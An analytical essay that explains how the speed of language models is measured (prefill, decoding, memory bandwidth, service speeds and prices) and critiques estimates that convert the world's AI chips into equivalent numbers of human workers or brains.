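Contest results can mislead for similar reasons. If an emulation running at 1/120 of human speed takes a one-hour test against an AI, it gets only 30 seconds of thinking time, so its loss doesn't show how the person would have done in an hour. If its synapses are fixed, losing a week-long contest may show only that it couldn't remember one day's work the next.

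## Measuring how fast an AI thinks on real hardware

Timing a language model is much easier than predicting the speed of an emulation, because language models already exist and companies sell access to them. The measured speed depends on the model, the chips it runs on and how many other people are using those chips at once.

### Reading at once, writing one token at a time

When someone sends a prompt, the model first processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, a stage called *prefill*. It stores intermediate results for each token in a *KV cache* so it doesn't have to process the prompt again. It then writes the answer one token at a time, a stage called *decoding*. Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so the model can't begin the tenth until it has chosen the ninth.

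A model reads a prompt much faster than it writes a response. Epoch AI calculated speeds for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights (the connection strengths learned in training), on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. If the hardware worked perfectly, the rack could read a prompt of 8,000 tokens in about a millisecond but would need 869 milliseconds to write 1,000 tokens, so it would read about 7,000 times as fast as it wrote.

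Writing is slow mainly because the chips have to fetch the weights from memory for every new token, and they do only a little arithmetic with each weight. Many models use only some of their weights, called the *active weights*, for any one token.

### From memory to tokens per second

*Memory bandwidth* is the amount of data that the chips can read from memory per second. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a simple upper limit on the speed for one user:

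**tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights read for each token**

Suppose a model has 100 gigabytes of active weights and runs on eight H100s. Each H100 can read 3.35 terabytes a second, so together they can read 26.8. Reading the weights once takes 100 gigabytes ÷ 26.8 terabytes a second, or about 3.7 milliseconds, so the model can write at most about 270 tokens a second. By the same formula, a phone that reads 77 gigabytes a second can run a 4-gigabyte model at a maximum of about 19 tokens a second, which is in the range people observe on current flagship phones.

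With ten times the bandwidth, each token would take 0.37 milliseconds and the limit would rise to 2,700 tokens a second. The weights and arithmetic would stay the same, so the model would give the same answers if any random choices between tokens also came out the same way. This corresponds to running a copied brain at a higher k.

Some ways of speeding up a model can change its answers. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. The 4-bit version can run four times as fast on the same chips, but rounding the weights makes it a slightly different model.

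If the eight H100s serve 64 users at once, they can fetch each weight once and use it for all 64 conversations. The total rises to about 17,000 tokens a second, but each user still gets at most 270.

Serving many users at once takes little extra time because decoding for one person leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives the example of a model with 7 billion weights on an A100. Memory bandwidth limits a single conversation to about 145 tokens a second, while the chip has enough arithmetic capacity for roughly 10,000.

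There is a point at which adding users does slow everyone down. These figures come from Epoch AI's formula for Kimi K2.6 on the GB200 rack, with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, and assume perfect hardware:

| Users at once | Tokens per second for each user | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 64 | 1,110 | 71,000 |
| 870 | 770 | 667,000 |
| 1,740 | 380 | 667,000 |

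Each extra user slows the rack a little because the rack also has to read that user's KV cache. At about 870 users, the rack reaches its full arithmetic capacity, and adding more users only divides that capacity further. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, this happens at about 130 users.

### What the simple sum leaves out

Real machines are a lot slower. Epoch AI compared its formula with 111 test runs and found that the chips achieved only about 30 per cent of their stated memory bandwidth, partly because they also spend time sending data to each other. Each step took another 5 milliseconds for overheads such as scheduling. With those corrections, a single user of the GB200 rack would get about 127 tokens a second instead of 1,150. The eight H100s would drop from 270 to 57, though this estimate is rougher because Epoch AI fitted its corrections to a different model.

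*Speculative decoding* recovers some of the loss. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in a single pass, which takes little longer than writing one token. Epoch AI estimates that this can at best triple decoding speed, which would bring the eight H100s back up to about 170.

The claim that ten times the bandwidth gives ten times the speed is also true only if nothing else limits the machine's speed. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured models with 7 to 8 billion weights serving one user. Nvidia's L4, a cheap chip, reached about 81 per cent of its peak bandwidth, but the H100 reached only 27 per cent. The H100 has 11 times the L4's bandwidth on paper, but it was less than 4 times as fast. The paper traces the gap to the machine's ordinary processor, which couldn't send instructions fast enough to keep an H100 busy.

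*LIMINAL* (2025) includes communication delays in its model of the limits on speed. It puts the maximum for Llama-405B, a large open model from Meta, at about 750 tokens a second per user with the best memory then in use. Quadrupling the memory bandwidth would roughly triple the speed. Getting past 10,000 tokens a second would take a different kind of change, such as using a smaller model or generating several tokens in parallel.

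### Erdil's 50 tokens a second

In January 2024, Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* reached a much lower figure by adding up delays in the arithmetic. A typical model had about 100 layers, and each needed at least two matrix multiplications in sequence. At 100 microseconds each, those 200 multiplications take 20 milliseconds per token, so the model can write 50 tokens a second. Erdil said this was why nobody was serving language models much faster.

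That assumes the company wants to use its chips efficiently. At the A100's minimum of 4.5 microseconds, all 200 multiplications would take 0.9 milliseconds, which allows about 1,100 tokens a second. So Erdil's figure is better read as an estimate of the economical speed for running a model in 2024 than as a physical limit.

### Current speeds and prices

Companies now sell the same model at several speeds. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is a good example because it runs on two kinds of hardware:

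| Service for GPT-5.6 Sol | Tokens per second | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64 or 102, in two measurements | $20 |
| Fast | Up to 2.5 times Standard | $40 |
| Ultrafast, on Cerebras chips | Up to 750 | None announced |

The Standard measurements are from two comparisons on the website of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models: *GPT-5.6 Sol (medium) vs. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* and *GPT-5.6 Sol (Max) vs. Grok 4.5 (High)*. The Fast figures are from OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers*, and the Ultrafast speed is from its *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026). For now, OpenAI offers Ultrafast only to selected customers.

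OpenAI advertises Ultrafast as up to 14 times faster than Standard, which implies a Standard speed of about 54 tokens a second. Artificial Analysis measured Standard at 102 tokens a second, which would make Ultrafast only about 7 times faster. "Up to" figures also describe the best case, while a measured speed depends on how busy the service was.

Cerebras gets its speed by keeping a model's weights in on-chip memory instead of fetching them from separate memory. Each chip is the size of a dinner plate and has 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory, according to Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, a post on the company's own blog. A large model's weights are spread across several chips, and the tokens pass from one to the next.

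Anthropic also sells a faster mode for some of its models. Claude Opus 5 writes 52.8 tokens a second at its standard setting, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, and its fast mode is roughly 2.5 times as quick, or about 130 tokens a second. Vercel, which resells access to the model, charges $50 per million output tokens for fast mode and describes it as the same model with more computing power per request. Anthropic's own price for fast mode fell from $150 on Opus 4.6 and 4.7 to $50 on Opus 4.8.

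### How much faster models could become

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* that LLMs could run far faster than they do on even the fastest services. He starts from a demonstration in which Cerebras ran a Llama model with 70 billion weights at 1,500 tokens a second and finished a programming task in 1.5 seconds. He wouldn't be surprised if a combination of improvements reduced this to about 10 milliseconds, a 150-fold speed-up.

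Some of his improvements are to the hardware. Engineers could run the chips at higher clock speeds with aggressive cooling, build a chip with one model's weights permanently wired in, or replace electronic circuits with optical ones. Others change the model, for example by merging its layers or training a smaller one to imitate it. He also suggests a programming language designed for AI, in which a whole program takes only a handful of tokens. And a system could prepare replies to a user's most likely answers while it waits for them.

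At 1,500 tokens a second, the original task used at most 2,250 tokens. Writing that many in 10 milliseconds would take 225,000 tokens a second, but *LIMINAL* predicts that hardware improvements alone won't be enough to go beyond 10,000. At 10,000 tokens a second, the model could write only 100 tokens in 10 milliseconds, so the program would have to be over 20 times shorter. Branwen's guess therefore depends heavily on changing the model and the task.

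That is fine for estimating how quickly a machine could produce a working program. It is less helpful for estimating how much faster today's model could think, because a small imitation with a new language might be worse at everything except that task. Branwen suggests running ten fast copies and choosing the best result to make up for the lost quality. As with repeated attempts in a test, this works only if something can recognise the best result within a few milliseconds.

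Branwen himself doubts that anyone will need complicated programs in milliseconds. But he seems right more generally that the speed of current services is a poor guide to what is possible, because it depends on what customers will pay for as well as what engineers know how to build.

### How fast people think

The speed of human thought is much harder to measure. Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of 190 studies found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, or about 5 tokens a second. Fifty tokens a second is 2,250 words a minute, over nine times as fast, though Erdil called it "not too far from human reading speed".

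Writing is also a more obvious comparison for decoding than reading is, because the model is producing text. A fast typist writes about 120 words a minute. But people usually spend longer thinking than typing, so typing speed makes them look slower than they are.

Epoch AI's estimate of digital workers assumes that people think at 380 words a minute, about 1.6 times reading speed. There is no agreed way to test this because nobody can count the words in another person's head. The psychologist Rodney Korba tried in 1990 by asking people to solve problems silently and then spell out in full what they had been thinking. Judging by the full versions, their silent thinking corresponded to more than 4,000 words a minute. Inner speech leaves out most of what a full sentence would contain, so the rate depends on whether you count the abbreviated words or the full ones.

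The comparison depends heavily on which writing speed is used. A model that writes 64 tokens a second produces 2,880 words a minute, while one that writes 750 tokens a second produces 33,750.

| Human rate | Words a minute | Model at 64 tokens a second | Model at 750 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast typing | 120 | 24 times as fast | 281 times |
| Silent reading | 238 | 12 times | 142 times |
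| Thinking, as Epoch AI assumes | 380 | 7.6 times | 89 times |
| Thinking, as AI 2027 assumes | 600 | 4.8 times | 56 times |
| Inner speech, spelled out in full | 4,000 | 0.7 times | 8.4 times |

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister measure thought in bits rather than words in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), and estimate that people think and act at about 10 bits a second. A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. A typist at 120 words a minute types about 10 characters a second, and because English is predictable, each character carries only about 1 bit. Someone solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded has to memorise one of about 4 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, which is 65 bits. Memorising it in 5.5 seconds works out to about 12 bits a second. The senses take in around a billion bits a second.

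Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied in *The Brain Works at More Than 10 Bits per Second* (2025) that these tasks miss much of what the brain does, such as controlling many muscles at once and continually correcting a movement. This is a good objection to treating 10 bits a second as the speed of the whole brain. It is a weaker objection to the narrower claim that people make deliberate choices slowly, and making deliberate choices is closer to what most people mean by thinking.

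The number also depends on how much context the calculation uses. In 2019, Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated that speech in 17 languages carries about 39 bits a second, nearly four times the typist's rate. They calculated how predictable each syllable was using only the syllable before it. A listener who knows the whole conversation can predict more, and so gets less new information from each syllable.

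Converting a model's text to bits doesn't make it easier to compare with a person's. At 1 bit per character, 64 tokens a second is about 240 bits a second, which is 24 times the typist's rate, the same ratio as before the conversion. Comparing the typist's 10 bits a second with the trillions of operations a chip performs each second would be a mistake, because the first is a person's output and the second is a machine's internal activity.

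Erdil makes nearly the opposite comparison. He notes that a brain's estimated 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to run a language model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second, and concludes that models don't think faster than people in any meaningful sense. But he is comparing amounts of computation. No person can use that capacity to write 1,000 tokens a second, and a model still finishes a page before a person does.

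### Why faster tokens can mean slower answers

Even between two language models, tokens per second can pick the wrong winner. In one of its comparisons, Artificial Analysis ran GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on the same set of tasks:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol (medium) | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 64 | 108 |
| Price per million output tokens | $20 | $12 |
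| Tokens per task | 8,000 | 18,000 |
| Writing time per task | 125 seconds | 164 seconds |
| Cost per task | $0.50 | $0.67 |
| Score | 39 | 30 |

Gemini generated tokens 68 per cent faster and at a lower price per token, but it used more than twice as many. It therefore took longer and cost more, and it still scored lower. The newsletter SemiAnalysis makes the same argument about prices, preferring cost per task to cost per token because a model that is expensive per token may need fewer tokens.

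A model can also spend a long time thinking before the user sees anything. At maximum effort, Sol wrote 102 tokens a second and xAI's Grok 4.5 wrote 60, but Sol took 92 seconds to start its answer and Grok took 11. Artificial Analysis found that a 500-token answer took 96.5 seconds in total from Sol and 19.2 from Grok. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, Sol scored 40 per cent and Grok 11. A user who wants a quick summary might reasonably choose Grok, while someone with a difficult programming job would probably rather wait for Sol.

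The same trade-off exists within a single model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 57 at maximum effort and takes 19.2 minutes per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. One setting lower, it scores 55 and takes 9.4 minutes. Gaining the last two points roughly doubles the time, so Astra's speed depends on its effort setting.

Generating tokens faster doesn't speed up the other parts of a job, such as running programs. Er reports that Ultrafast completed tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, 5.6 times as fast as Standard, although it writes up to 14 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, we would expect this if about 12 per cent of the original time went on things other than writing. In a test by Cerebras, Sol finished 2,500 exam questions in 11 hours 11 minutes, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours 27 minutes. Sol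 was therefore seven times as fast overall, although it generated tokens eleven times as fast. Each model ran in its own company's harness, and Cerebras sells the faster chips, so an independent repeat would be useful.

### Timing a finished task

The most useful measure of speed is the time from the request to a finished result of a stated quality, reported with the hardware or service used and the cost. That time should include failed attempts and any checking by a person. Prompt length also matters because it can change the price. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI doubles its input price and charges 1.5 times as much for output once a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, whereas Anthropic doesn't.

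Suppose a company needs a short program that passes all its tests and a five-minute review by an engineer who costs $60 an hour. On each attempt, Sol reads 50,000 tokens, writes 24,000 and waits 100 seconds for the tests to run. Each attempt is independent and has a 60 per cent chance of passing.

1. On Standard, at 64 tokens a second, writing takes 375 seconds, so an attempt takes 475. On Ultrafast, at 750 tokens a second, writing takes 32 seconds and an attempt takes 132.
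2. Sol needs 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7, attempts on average. That is 13 minutes on Standard and just under 4 on Ultrafast.
3. The review adds five minutes to each, which brings the totals to about 18 and 9 minutes.
4. At Standard prices, an attempt costs $0.20 for reading and $0.48 for writing. With repeats and the review, the finished program costs about $6. If Ultrafast charged ten times as much per token, the program would cost about $16.

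An engineer who takes 50 minutes to write the program needs 55 minutes with the same review, and costs $55. On this task, Sol is therefore about three times as fast on Standard as the engineer, and about six times as fast on Ultrafast. Comparing Sol's token speed with the assumed human rate of 380 words a minute would have given ratios of 7.6 and 89.

The average doesn't show how long the slowest tasks take. About 6 per cent of the time, Sol would fail its first three attempts, and on Standard it would have spent nearly 24 minutes without completing the task. It is therefore worth reporting how long the slowest tenth of tasks took and how many the model never finished.

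## Converting computer chips into numbers of people

Timing a finished task compares one machine with one person, but an AI company runs many tasks at once. To convey the scale of its work, people often divide its output by what one person produces, or its computing power by what one brain needs. Both calculations give a number of people, but the results for the same chips can differ by a factor of several million.

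### Epoch AI's count for OpenAI

The October 2025 estimate of 7 million digital workers is a good one to work through, because Epoch AI published its steps. It begins with the number of tokens that OpenAI's models generate in a day, which Epoch AI estimated in two ways:

1. **From the chips.** OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used about 44 per cent of them, or 480,000, to run models for its users. Epoch AI assumed that these chips achieved 5 to 30 per cent of their peak speed, which gives around 10²⁵ FLOP a day. It guessed that GPT-5 uses 50 to 300 billion weights per token, at 2 operations each, so a token takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP. That works out to roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.
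2. **From usage.** ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025 and was growing nearly sixfold a year, which suggests about 4 billion a day by September. At an assumed 4,000 tokens per message, that is 16 trillion tokens. Adding a quarter for businesses that build OpenAI's models into their own software makes 20 trillion.

Epoch AI combined the two into a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. As a check, it noted that Google's models had processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, which it converted to 35 trillion a day (dividing by 31 days gives about 32 trillion). This support is weaker than it looks because Google's count probably includes the tokens its models read, as Epoch AI assumed for a similar Google figure in 2026. If the models read eight tokens for each one they write, Google's wrote only about 3.5 trillion a day. Sam Altman's rough figure for an AI company at the end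 of 2025 was 10 trillion, so 19 trillion for OpenAI could easily be twice the true number.

The next step is to decide how much makes one worker:

| What counts as one person | Amount per day | People |
|---|---|---|
| Someone thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| Eight software tasks that each take a person an hour, done by GPT-5 | 800,000 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |
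| A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 116,000 |

The range for the software tasks is eight times the number of tokens GPT-5 used on an hour-long task. Epoch AI took that token count from METR's measurements of AI agents.

Epoch AI combined the text-based and task-based counts because it didn't know how much human thought one GPT-5 token is worth. GPT-5 can translate a document with far fewer tokens than a person would use thinking about it, but it can need many more to debug a program. The combined median is 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The task-based count seems to have had more influence, because the median is close to the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale (7.5 million). The median implies that a digital worker uses about 2.7 million tokens a day, 11 times as many as the person in the first row.

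OpenAI's stock of chips soon exceeded this estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the stock at 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, with an interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. It also reports that OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and running models in 2025. At the same number of workers per chip, half of that stock would supply nearly 13 million workers.

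### The error in the comparison with brains

Epoch AI describes the brain-based count as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million. The ratio is actually 70 if the brain-based count is rounded to 100,000, as Epoch AI does, and 60 without the rounding. Using the text-based count of 80 million wouldn't give 500 either, since that is about 700 times the unrounded brain-based count.

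The comparison also mixes different working hours. The 116,000 brains would run day and night, whereas one of Epoch AI's workers does eight hours' work a day. In 24 hours, the brains would do as much work as 347,000 people on eight-hour days, which reduces the ratio to about 20.

Most of the remaining difference comes from how much arithmetic each token takes. A person thinking at 380 words a minute goes through about 8.4 tokens a second, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 120 trillion operations per token. GPT-5 performs roughly half a trillion, or about 1/225 as many. It needs 11 times as many tokens for the same work, so in total it uses about 1/20 as many operations as the brain.

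Anyone who accepts the brain-based count therefore has to explain why a model that does so little arithmetic per token can do an hour of a programmer's work. Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s covers everything the brain does, including seeing and moving, and GPT-5 doesn't have to do most of that to debug code.

### How many chips the world has

We can apply the same conversions to all the AI chips in the world once we know how many there are. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts them in H100-equivalents, based on each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations.

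By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of these were in operation if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of the chips in operation. Other chips ran video generators, biology models and the software that chooses what people see on social media.

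*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. According to *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the total stock grew by a factor of 2.6 in the year to mid-2026. If it kept growing at that rate, it would have reached 40 million in the autumn of 2026 and more than 50 million by the end of the year. These two figures are extrapolations, so the conversions below use the 20 million that Epoch AI estimated from actual sales.

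Counts of chips are easy to confuse with counts of H100-equivalents. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues also cite Epoch AI for a figure of 20 million, but they describe it as the number of AI chips in data centres. They expect about 200 million by the end of 2028. A count of physical chips must be converted to H100-equivalents before it can be used in any of these calculations.

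### One stock of chips, three populations

| What one "person" is | H100-equivalents for each | Number from 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| An emulated brain at roughly human speed | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| A brain's worth of arithmetic, with every chip at its peak | 0.5 | 40 million |
| A digital worker, at Epoch AI's ratio | 0.07 | 290 million |

Dividing 7 million digital workers by 480,000 H100-equivalents gives about 15 workers per H100-equivalent. With 40 million H100-equivalents, all three counts would double, to 2,000 emulations, 80 million brains and about 580 million workers.

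The highest count is nearly 300,000 times the lowest because each row assumes a different program. An emulation needs enough memory for every synapse. If each emulation takes the 10,000 to 40,000 chips estimated earlier, the world could run between 500 and 2,000 emulations.

The estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain is for a hypothetical program that would do everything a brain does without copying its cells. Nobody has written that program or knows which number format it would need, and the count depends on the format. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's peak as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which equals about two brains per chip. The chip is half as fast with 16-bit numbers, so each one equals about one brain and the total falls to 20 million.

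Digital workers run on existing software, so their number is the easiest to test. They are also the least like people, because the ratio covers only work that GPT-5 could do in 2025.

### Utilisation and working hours

Chips seldom reach their peak speed. Epoch AI's figure of 10²⁵ FLOP a day is about 12 per cent of what 480,000 H100s could do if they ran at their 8-bit peak all day. Applying that share to the brain-based count changes it a great deal:

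| How the brains are counted | Number from 20 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Every chip at its peak | 40 million |
| Every chip at 12 per cent of its peak | 4.8 million |
| The same, expressed as people who work eight hours a day | 14 million |

The estimate of 290 million digital workers needs no correction for chip efficiency or for computers running around the clock. Epoch AI divided the tokens that OpenAI's models generate in 24 hours, which already reflect how efficiently the chips run, by the tokens equivalent to one person's eight-hour working day. Multiplying the result by three because computers don't sleep would count the extra 16 hours twice. The 290 million are equivalent to about 97 million people working at any one moment.

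That number needs a different correction, because it is calculated as if every chip ever sold were running models like GPT-5. If 16 million H100-equivalents are in operation and half of them are used for research or training, the number of workers falls to about 120 million. No single employer could hire them all, either. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

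"Utilisation" has more than one meaning, so a percentage from one calculation may not be valid in another. Epoch AI's 5 to 30 per cent is the share of its peak arithmetic speed that a chip achieves while running a model. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses 40 to 70 per cent for how heavily companies use the chips they have assigned to running models, and 10 to 30 per cent for the share of China's entire stock of chips in use at a given moment.

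The choice of percentage can matter more than the rest of the calculation. ChinaTalk estimated that China's AI work needs at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, then divided by 20 per cent to get a total stock of 2.8 million. Using 10 per cent would have given 5.6 million, and 30 per cent would have given 1.9 million. A colleague's separate count of chip shipments came to 2.7 million, which gives some support to the 20 per cent figure, though ChinaTalk admits that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

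### Why an H100-equivalent does not buy a fixed amount of work

A chip's arithmetic speed is a poor guide to how many agents it can serve, because an agent's long working history takes up memory. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore compares chips by memory, chip-to-chip connections and FLOP/s. According to a Russian news article, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the index estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once when each has 262,000 tokens of stored context. By this measure, one Nvidia GB300 chip can do the work of eight H200s, although its lead in 8-bit arithmetic is much smaller.

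By this index, the world's capacity for running agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in the year to mid-2026, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew by a factor of 2.6. An average H100-equivalent could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work at the end of that year as at the start. The ratio of 15 workers per H100-equivalent dates from autumn 2025, so it would now be too low for the same model and kind of task. But the index only estimates performance. In a test with the open model Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved about half the throughput that the index predicted.

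The length of the context can change the count even more than the choice of chip. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could write if they all ran Kimi K2.6. At the end of 2025 there were 3.4 million of these chips, and they made up about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Dividing Epoch AI's results by its own two rates for a day's work gives:

| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Tokens written per second | Workers at 240,000 tokens a day | Workers at 800,000 to 8 million tokens a day |
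|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 7.2 billion | 220 million to 2.2 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 2.2 billion | 65 to 650 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 180 million | 5 to 54 million |

Every row uses the same chips and model. Requests from coding agents average around 25,000 tokens, but a long session can reach several hundred thousand, so the bottom row is probably the most realistic for agents that spend hours on one job. Combining the number of tokens the chips produce in short chats with the number of tokens per task in long jobs would greatly overestimate the number of workers.

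These are also limits on supply, and the number of tokens the chips generate depends on customer demand. Epoch AI estimated demand very roughly at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, growing about tenfold a year, while the chips' capacity grows about 3.4 times a year. If that continues, the price of running large models should rise, and some tasks that now look cheap to give to AI will become expensive.

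### Other exchange rates

In *Compute as People*, Milkweed uses prices to convert chips into numbers of people. In METR's tests, AI did about 13 hours of human work for $80, or about $6 an hour. Renting an H100 on Amazon's cloud cost about twice that per hour, so half an hour of H100 time would replace an hour of expert work. Milkweed estimated that the world had 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, enough to do 8 million hours of work every hour, and compared this with about a billion knowledge workers. Even if AI could do every office task, there would be enough chips to replace only about 1 per cent of those workers.

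The answer is sensitive to the rental price. At $2 an hour, the price the emulation estimate assumed, $6 buys three hours of H100 time rather than half an hour, and the estimate falls from 8 million workers to 1.3 million. Milkweed also compares machines that run all day with people who work only part of it. If people work eight-hour days, the original 8 million would be equivalent to 24 million workers, or 2.4 per cent of the billion.

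In *A Person of Compute*, the programmer George Hotz (geohot) defines one person as 20 petaFLOP/s (one petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s). A rack of 64 A100 chips provided that much compute, cost about $250,000 in 2023 and used 30 kilowatts. He calculated that a $100 billion computer, as expensive as the International Space Station, would amount to 400,000 people, which he called "one Tampa of compute", and thought this was the most anyone could hope to build. The world's chips at the end of 2025 came to about a million people by his definition.

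Geohot also measures training in person-years. Meta's largest LLaMA model trained for 500 hours, or about three weeks, on 32 people's worth of chips, which he calls about two person-years. But the chips ran through nights and weekends, for a total of 16,000 person-hours. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year would take eight years to work that many hours.

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do almost any professional's work. *Counting AGIs* estimates how many copies of an AGI its developer could run at first. It divides the available computing power by the amount each copy needs. In one version, an H100 chip running GPT-4 writes 256 tokens a second, while a person produces between 52 words a minute (typing) and 10 words a second (a generous total for writing, thinking and speaking). By this measure, one chip replaces between 19 and 220 people.

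Here are the exchange rates side by side, all converted into people working at the same moment:

| Exchange rate | People per H100 | From 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's text output against human typing or thinking | 19 to 220 | 380 million to 4.4 billion |
| Epoch AI's digital workers | 4.9 | 97 million |
| Half an H100-hour per hour of expert work | 2 | 40 million |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, at 8-bit peak | 2 | 40 million |
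| 20 petaFLOP/s per person, at 16-bit peak | 0.05 | 1 million |
| Full emulation | 0.00005 | 1,000 |

The top row is so high because it treats a GPT-4 token as worth a human one. *Counting AGIs* tries to correct for this with a factor called *capabilities per token*. A value of 0.001 means that the AI needs 1,000 tokens to do what a person does with one. But the essay's formula puts the factor in the wrong place, dividing by it along with the computing power per AGI. A system that wastes 999 tokens in every 1,000 would then have a population 1,000 times larger instead of 1,000 times smaller. The correct version is:

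**population = computing power × capabilities per token ÷ computing power per AGI**

The factor may be well below 1 when AGI first arrives. *Counting AGIs* points out that a developer could reach human-level results sooner by letting a weaker model think for much longer, but the available chips would then run fewer copies.

The essay's overall average is also hard to use. The average of all its estimates is 2.8 billion AGIs, but it drops to 61 million without the ten highest and ten lowest. When estimates differ by factors of thousands, a few enormous ones determine the average, so a median with a range is more informative.

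### The case against counting workers

The counts based on today's models apply only to tasks those models can do. Epoch AI says that OpenAI could not do the jobs of 7 million people, and Milkweed attaches the same condition to the half-hour of H100 time. A headline about "7 million digital workers" omits this condition, and most readers will imagine 7 million workers who can do any task.

When AI can do only part of the work, reducing the number of digital workers in proportion isn't enough, because the work left to humans limits how many a firm can use. Suppose a firm has 100 employees, and AI can do 60 per cent of the work but none of the rest. If all the employees move to the remaining 40 per cent, the firm can produce two and a half times as much as before. The AI's share of that output is equivalent to the work of 150 employees, so the firm can use at most 150 digital workers, even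 if OpenAI could supply 7 million.

Failed attempts also reduce the count. The task-based rate uses the number of tokens GPT-5 needs to do a task. If GPT-5 succeeds on only half its attempts, and failures use as many tokens as successes, the range falls from 2.4–24 million workers to 1.2–12 million.

Meta's use of AI is a useful test of the text-based rate. According to Epoch AI, Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch estimates to be around 1 million written tokens per employee per day. At 240,000 tokens per worker per day, that equals about four digital workers for each employee, or about 350,000 in total. The task-based rate gives between an eighth of a digital worker and one and a quarter per employee. These lower figures are much easier to believe, though even they assume that all the tokens went to work somebody needed.

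### What the count is good for

The people who make these estimates mostly want to know whether AI could soon transform the economy. Companies can double their stock of chips in a year, which is much faster than a country's population can grow. If AI could replace workers completely, the workforce could grow many times faster than it does today. Epoch AI treats the number of digital workers as one of three things we would need to know, along with how close AI is to replacing people fully and how quickly both are changing. It expects the count to become more meaningful as AI learns to do more tasks, and eventually to be a lower bound on AI's economic effect, since AI will also do things that no person can.

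A rough count can still answer a question if every number in its range gives the same answer. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 10,000 people. Even 400,000 digital workers, the low end of Epoch's interval, would outnumber them 40 to 1. So if AI could do those people's research, a shortage of chips to run the AI researchers probably wouldn't hold the work back. The work might still have to wait for experiments, which need chips of their own.

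Epoch AI's median of seven million workers, however, would be too few to cause explosive growth in the world economy, even if each could fully replace a person. Milkweed similarly used the 1 per cent figure to explain why AI hadn't had a bigger economic impact. But he also expected the cost of running models to keep falling at least tenfold a year, which would raise the figure from 1 per cent of knowledge workers in 2025 to 10 per cent in 2026 and 100 per cent in 2027. The conclusion that AI's workforce is small could therefore be out of date within a couple of years. It would also be much less secure at the top of Epoch AI's interval, which is 300 million workers.

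### What any such figure must state

| State this | How much it can change the answer |
|---|---|
| Whose chips, on what date, and whether they are sold, running or assigned to this work | From 290 million workers to 120 million for the world's stock |
| The number format, and whether the chips run at their peak or at a measured speed | 2 times for the format, 8 times for 12 per cent utilisation |
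| The model, and the length of its context | 40 times between short chats and long agent sessions |
| What one person is: an emulation, an amount of arithmetic, a rate of text or a finished task | Up to about 4.4 million times |
| Whether the people work at the same moment or on eight-hour days | 3 times |
| Which tasks the count covers, and how often the AI succeeds | 2 times at a 50 per cent success rate, and no workers at all for tasks it can't do |
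| The range as well as the central estimate | 750 times between the ends of Epoch AI's interval |

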